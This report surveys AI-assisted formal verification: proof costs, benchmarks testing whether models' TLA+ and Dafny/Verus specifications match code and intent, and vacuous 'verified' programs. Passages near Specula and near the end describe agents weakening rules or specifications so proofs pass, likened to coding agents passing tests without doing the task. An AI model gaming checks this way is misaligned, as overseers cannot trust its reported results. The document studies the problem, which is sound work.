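Like the OSS-Fuzz proofs, this one is about a small test program linked to the library. It covers setting up a one-to-one conversation and exchanging messages. It doesn't cover group chats, the Android and iOS apps, or attacks that extract secrets from side effects such as timing. It also leaves out key generation, and a phone that generated predictable keys would have no security however good the rest of the code was.

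### What the proofs cost

The seL4 team wrote about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that rate, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. This exaggerates the saving, because agents write longer proofs than people do. The seL4 proof also covers everything the microkernel does, while most of the OSS-Fuzz theorems mainly rule out crashes. Even so, no company would have paid for even a hundredth of that work.

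Estimates for smaller projects are more reliable because someone estimated the human effort for the same task. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI translated 1,276 definitions and theorems from Rocq into Lean and proved the translations correct. The company estimates that people would have needed three person-months for the translation and two and a half person-years for the proofs. A program generated all the specifications, so no one had to decide what "correct" meant in each case. AI reduced the effort for the Move borrow checker only four- or fivefold, and Sergey had to supply the ideas for the difficult parts. So far, AI seems to save the most time where specifications are generated automatically and the proofs need persistence more than new ideas.

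Keles thinks Kleppmann's prediction has already come true, citing the number of verification start-ups and the interest from people who build the leading coding tools. This shows that formal verification has caught on among people who work with AI, though many programmers have never used it. Kleppmann suspected that the last obstacle would be cultural, because engineers would be slow to notice that the methods had become practical.

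Cost also still matters, because a proof about machine code applies to only one compiled program. If the developers fix a typo in an error message or update their compiler, they need a new proof. Even small changes to seL4 were expensive to re-verify. An agent can start on the new proof as soon as the code changes, but a project that releases a new version every week would have to pay for a new proof each time. Lim and colleagues want to reduce the number of tokens each proof takes and to reuse proofs when several programs share the same library.

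## Late 2026: whether a program's specification says what was wanted

Once agents can write the proofs, people mainly have to make sure that the proofs are about the right thing. Tolmach and Klaus point out that many proofs are about a formal description of a program, which may not match the code, and that the specification may differ from what people wanted. A proof checker can't detect either problem.

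### When the description doesn't match the code

The benchmark *SysMoBench* (2025) tests whether language models can describe real software in TLA+, a formal language for systems in which several computers or threads run at once. A TLA+ description sets out the states a system can be in and the steps that lead from one to another. A tool can then search those states for any that break a rule, such as a state where two servers have both won an election.

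The benchmark's creators had asked Claude to describe Etcd, a database that coordinates groups of servers. The result had correct syntax and ran without errors, but it was essentially copied from the appendix of the paper on Raft, the general method that Etcd is based on, and had little to do with Etcd's own code. The team described this in May 2026 on the blog of SIGOPS, a society for operating systems researchers.

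Another example concerns ZooKeeper, a program with a similar purpose. When its servers elect a leader, each one records the votes it receives, and if a server changes its vote, the new vote replaces the old one. A description by Claude Sonnet kept both. In simplified Python, the difference is this:

```python
# What ZooKeeper does
votes = {}
votes["server 3"] = "server 1"
votes["server 3"] = "server 5"          # replaces the earlier vote

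# What the description does
votes = set()
votes.add(("server 3", "server 1"))
votes.add(("server 3", "server 5"))     # keeps both votes
```

Suppose there are five servers. Servers 1 and 2 vote for server 1, and servers 4 and 5 vote for server 5. If server 3 switches its vote from server 1 to server 5, server 5 really wins 3 to 2. In the description, both of server 3's votes count, so the result is 3 to 3 and both candidates have a majority. Someone checking the description could therefore find a fault that ZooKeeper doesn't have.

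The same description left out a step that happens in every election. When a ZooKeeper server receives a message from a later round, it advances its own round counter and then handles the message. In Claude's description, the server could not handle such a message. An omission like this is more dangerous than a false alarm, because a proof about the description wouldn't cover what the real program does next.

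SysMoBench detects these errors by recording real runs of each program. It splits each recording into single steps and checks whether the description allows each one. The step where server 3 changes its vote would fail this check, because the real program ends up with one vote from server 3 and the description ends up with two.

Leading models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on whether their descriptions matched the code. They averaged 41% on whether the descriptions obeyed rules that the real system should obey, with a range from 16% to 81% for Gemini 3.1. The models did well on simple locks and much worse on systems spread over several computers.

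Those scores are for models without an agent's tools. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) tested agents on five systems, using Claude Opus 4.8. An ordinary coding agent scored 70% on conformance. Their own agent, Specula, scored 100% on every measure. It records runs of the real program and revises its description of the program until the description matches the runs.

A score of 100% doesn't show that a description is right, because the conformance check is a kind of test. SIGOPS mentions a lock with one operation that never ran during the recordings, so the benchmark had nothing to compare with that part of the description. An agent could also pass by writing a description that allows every possible step. To prevent this, Specula also checks that the description obeys the system's rules, but Cheng and colleagues warn that agents sometimes weaken the rules too.

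An imperfect description can still be useful for finding bugs. Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems, at a median cost of $57 per system. It tries to reproduce each bug in the real program before reporting it, so a mistake in the description wastes time but rarely leads to a false report. The team reported 89 of the bugs to developers, who have confirmed 68. One was a deadlock, where threads wait forever, that had been in the GCC compiler's library for parallel programs for at least five years. Someone who wants to show that a program has no bugs can't check the result this way, because there is no bug to reproduce.

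The proofs about 123 open-source libraries mostly avoid this problem because they are about compiled machine code, so no language model has to interpret the source code. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating programs into formal descriptions by fixed rules. Correcting a mistake in a rule then corrects every translation that uses it. They also suggest running the description and the original program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. Similarly, for programs that have to be fast, Keles favours proving a simple version correct and then testing the fast version against it. These comparisons only sample the possible inputs, but they take much less work than proving two versions equivalent.

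### A maximum function that returns 0

Even a perfect description of the code is little help if the specification is wrong or missing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three checks that people often combine under the word "verified":

1. Does the verifier accept the program and its proof?
2. Does the proof refer to a named specification?
3. Does that specification capture what the user asked for?

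One of their examples is a function that should return the largest number in a list. A version in Dafny could look like this:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result >= 0
}

method Maximum(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The `ensures` line is a postcondition, which states what must be true of the result. Here it refers to `MaxCorrect`, which, despite its name, only requires the result to be at least 0. The function always returns 0, so Dafny accepts it, even though the right answer for [5, 3, 7] is 7. This program passes the first two checks and fails the third. Without the `ensures` line it would fail the second check too, and Dafny would still accept it.

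A proper specification for a function that finds the largest number in a list must require that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger. Without the first requirement, the function could return 9 for [5, 3, 7]. Without the second, it could return 3. The specification also needs a precondition, a statement of which inputs are allowed, because no program could meet both requirements for an empty list.

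Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier group's method, then applied the first two checks to the resulting programs. On the HumanEval problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, and 1.9% had one that referred to a named specification. The example in the method's prompt had no postcondition either, so the model was probably copying its form. The prompt gave the expected results in test statements, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs. For most of these programs, Dafny had checked things like whether the program always finishes, but not whether its answers are right.

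Of the programs, 92.6% passed HumanEval's original tests and 77.4% passed the larger EvalPlus suite. But at least 355 programs that Dafny accepted failed a test.

The 1.9% figure is easy to misread because, as Vempaty and colleagues caution, a proof without a named specification isn't necessarily empty. For a function that doubles a number, the postcondition `result == 2 * x` is a complete specification, but it fails the second check because it doesn't refer to anything by name. A named specification that is always true would pass. The 94.7% figure is more informative because a program with no postcondition has no general specification for its result, named or unnamed.

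The researchers also tested their own system, which rejects any program that fails the second check. Of the programs that passed, 11.48% on one set of Rust problems and 14.82% on another still failed hidden tests. The specifications may have been too weak, but the fault could also be in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests.

On the second set, 1,316 programs passed the hidden tests. The researchers put these through further checks, which included running each postcondition on right and wrong answers to see whether it accepted the right ones and rejected the wrong ones. Only 535 programs, or 41%, passed these further checks. A program can therefore be right even though its specification would also have accepted a wrong one.

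### Testing the specification

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested specifications on a larger scale in *Verus-SpecGym*. They gave models 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and asked them to write a specification for each in Verus. They then ran the specifications on examples to see whether each accepted the valid inputs and right answers and rejected the rest.

Many of the examples were useful because contestants had designed them to break each other's programs by exposing mistakes that ordinary tests miss. Checking only valid inputs and right answers would have raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 58% to 77%.

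The paper illustrates the possible mistakes with a simple task: given a sorted list, find the first position of a number k, or return −1 if k isn't there. Positions count from 0. Each of these four specifications is wrong in a different way:

| Mistake in the specification | Example that exposes it | Effect on a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Allows only lists without repeats | The valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | A program that fails on repeats can pass |
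| Allows unsorted lists | The invalid list 3, 2, 3 | A correct program may fail |
| Doesn't allow the answer −1 | Looking for 24 in the first list | Every program fails |
| Allows any position of k | Position 3 for 20, which first appears at position 1 | A program that returns the wrong position can pass |

Somebody trying to write the proof would probably notice the second and third mistakes. The first and fourth are more dangerous because they make the proof easier.

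The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a correct specification for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 57.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%, and three open models for between 21.5% and 25.5%. Each agent had at most 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. All these models are now out of date, so current ones probably do better.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that a model may be able to solve a problem it cannot specify. They looked at 187 problems that GPT-5.3-Codex had specified wrongly, and it had solved 153 of them in Python. The model also judged its own specifications unreliably, approving 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

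Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, compared model-written specifications with reference specifications that came with the problems. Only 42.3% of the programs and proofs that Verus accepted passed all three of the paper's checks without raising a concern. In one example, a function had to return the shortest list in a collection. Its specification required the right length but didn't require the result to be in the collection, so for [1, 2] and [3] it allowed the answer [9].

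A concern isn't always a real error. Some arose because Verus failed to prove that two specifications were equivalent, which doesn't show that they differ. Others came from mistakes in the references. The researchers picked out 61 suspicious references from 762 and found likely defects in 36 of them. After they repaired one of these, 10 of the 11 model-written specifications that had failed against it were equivalent to the corrected version.

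Models did much better when researchers gave them tests. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) compared model-written Dafny specifications for 110 programs with solutions written by people. It found problems in only four specifications, and Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four after the researchers added tests that were supposed to fail.

Tests are particularly effective here because Dafny can use them to check a specification without running the program:

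```dafny
method Test() {
  var m := Maximum([5, 3, 7]);
  assert m == 7;
}
```

Dafny works out what `Maximum` returns from its postcondition alone and ignores the code inside. If the postcondition only requires a result of at least 0, Dafny can't prove that `m` is 7, so it reports an error. This one example exposes the weak specification, but a specification that passed it could still miss other cases.

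A model can also write a bad specification because it has seen bad code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports a study in which models wrote specifications for incorrect programs. Sometimes the specification let the verifier accept the incorrect program. In more than half of those cases (82% for GPT-5.5), the incorrect code had misled the model, and the specification wasn't merely too weak. It therefore seems safer to write the specification from the requirements before showing the model any code.

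That isn't always possible, because many requirements exist only in the code and its history. Specula cited code or comments as evidence for 87% of the rules it inferred. In Raft, a server should report data as committed only once it is stored on disk. The database MongoDB can be set to report it earlier, when most of the servers have it in memory. Specula found in the project's history that the developers had done this deliberately to save time, so it wrote a weaker rule. It would have reported this behavior as a bug if it had relied on the Raft paper alone, and reading only the code could have led it to mistake a real bug for a design choice.

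### What people can specify

Keles doubts that some software could ever have a complete specification. A database is like a car's engine, whose job engineers can state precisely, whereas a user interface is more like the seat. There are guidelines for designing a good seat, and drivers have preferences, but no formula determines whether a seat is correct. One could prove that a button always stays on the screen, but not that people will find it easy to use. Keles therefore wants people to say which properties of software they have proved, instead of calling it "formally verified".

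In an earlier post, Keles noted that most programs have no formal specification, and many don't even have an informal one. Some properties are also easier to measure than to prove. A program's speed depends on details of the processor that are very hard to describe formally, but anyone can run the program and time it.

People who favour verification are more optimistic. category.xyz recommends defining correctness to rule out anything people would consider a bug. This is realistic for a rule about whether accounts can pay their fees, but much less realistic for a whole app.

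Their stronger argument is that many valuable properties can be stated briefly. Almost everyone wants a program not to crash, and anyone can write that down without studying the program's purpose. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of lean-zip, where decompressing a compressed file must return the original. A user can understand that requirement without knowing how compression works.

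But short properties leave a lot out. The key-value store that stored nothing could have been proved never to crash. A compression program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy the lean-zip requirement. Proving these properties doesn't show that a program does its job, but it is still worth doing because a crash or a corrupted file can do serious damage.

Another argument is that people find bugs by trying to write a specification. To specify a queue that several threads share, someone has to decide what happens if memory runs out, whether items must leave in the order they arrived, and which operations other threads can interrupt. A programmer may not have thought about any of these. Cherny's 16 sets of fixes for the Claude Agent SDK came from this kind of work. In Anthropic's test on logic bugs, knowing the rule that each bug broke also helped Claude a lot, but somebody had to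 supply that rule.

Some of the people making these arguments sell verification. Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* lists four companies that do: Harmonic, Theorem, Axiom Math and &Truth. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded &Truth, told the publication that testing tools find a lot of problems but users never know whether one more is left. A proof settles that for a particular property but doesn't show that the list of properties is complete, so the user still has to decide when to stop adding to it.

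Tolmach and Klaus also work for a verification company, so they have a commercial reason to stress that specifications need expert attention. The benchmark results support them on this point. It matters less who reports a bug, because a developer can confirm it by reproducing it.

### How theorems and specifications differ

Mathematicians have several advantages when they check a formal statement, especially for a famous theorem:

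| | Famous theorem | Typical program |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the statement | Many specialists, over years | A few developers, or only a model |
| How long it stays the same | Decades or centuries | Until the requirements change |
| What else must be right | The logic, the proof checker and the definitions | Also the descriptions of the hardware, the operating system and other code |
| What a mistake can cost | Wasted work and corrections to later results | Crashes, lost data or a security breach |

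Thousands of mathematicians know what Fermat's Last Theorem means, and any of them who knows Lean can check that the one-line formal version matches it. A specification for a company's billing system is harder to check, because few people outside the company know exactly what the system should do, and those who know may disagree.

Verified software once had a form of vetting too. Keles notes that people trusted the specifications of CompCert and seL4 partly because the researchers had reputations to protect, reviewers had examined the work closely, and other researchers had built on it. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold. There are not enough reviewers to examine all of it as closely.

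Even experts working from a published standard make mistakes. The *Cryspen Series* (2026), by the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software, describes three bugs the consultancy found in a verified library from the company Cryspen. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers, and the third was in a correctness proof. The two companies were in a public dispute, and Cryspen had written that nobody had found a bug in the verified code.

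A theorem's statement also stays the same. Fermat's claim dates from about 1637, according to Anthropic, and once it has been stated correctly in Lean, nobody will have to do that work again. A program's requirements change much more often. Once MongoDB's developers let it report data as committed before the data reached a disk, the old rule that data had to reach a disk first no longer held for a correct program. Any proof of that rule would have failed, and someone would have had to decide whether the code or the specification was wrong.

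The trusted base tends to be larger for software as well. The specifications for Signal's code are several times as long as the definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups. The definitions for software must also match something outside the proof, such as a real chip. Keles cites research which found that failures in formally verified distributed systems were likely caused by wrong assumptions about the unverified parts.

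Fedorin (2026) argues in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that most specifications can only be judged by how the software interacts with the outside world. If so, a better programming language or proof checker can't settle whether the specification is right, and the developers may have to watch people use the program to find out.

Mistakes in software usually do more immediate harm than mistakes in mathematics. When OpenAI withdrew three mathematics papers a day after releasing them, the harm was mostly wasted time for readers. If a specification for an encryption program allows predictable keys, an attacker can exploit the omission before anyone notices it. Developers can often fix the program with a short patch, but the patch doesn't protect secrets already stolen.

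### Mathematics without a familiar statement

These advantages are smaller for a theorem that few people know. In summer 2026 the computer scientist Dmitriy Traytel wanted a project that Claude could work on without much supervision. He chose a recent theorem about the conditions for beating the stock market, partly because a second cousin who had co-authored it was coming to visit (Traytel 2026, *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*). Three weeks later, Claude had written more than 100,000 lines of Isabelle, and the proof was complete.

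Traytel knows Isabelle well but admits he is "quite clueless about financial mathematics". The theorem's statement is complicated, so an Isabelle expert can't confirm that it matches the one in the paper just by reading it. The people who wrote the paper know what the theorem should be, but to check the match they would need to understand the Isabelle version. A company that orders verified software is often in the same position, because its customers know what they want but its engineers are the ones who can read the specification.

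Models make similar mistakes in mathematics and in program verification. When the translator turned x into a natural number, a false claim about 3ˣ = 5 became provable because no natural number satisfies the equation. Similarly, if no input satisfies the precondition in a program's specification, every program meets that specification. An agent whose reward depends on finishing the proof has an incentive to make such changes, much as coding agents sometimes pass tests without doing the task.

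Fedorin observes that people already ask whether the enormous new proofs in mathematics prove what their authors claim. That was easy to check for the Riemann hypothesis but is much harder for the Hodge conjecture, with its thousands of lines of new definitions. Checking whether a compression program returns the original file requires far less reading.
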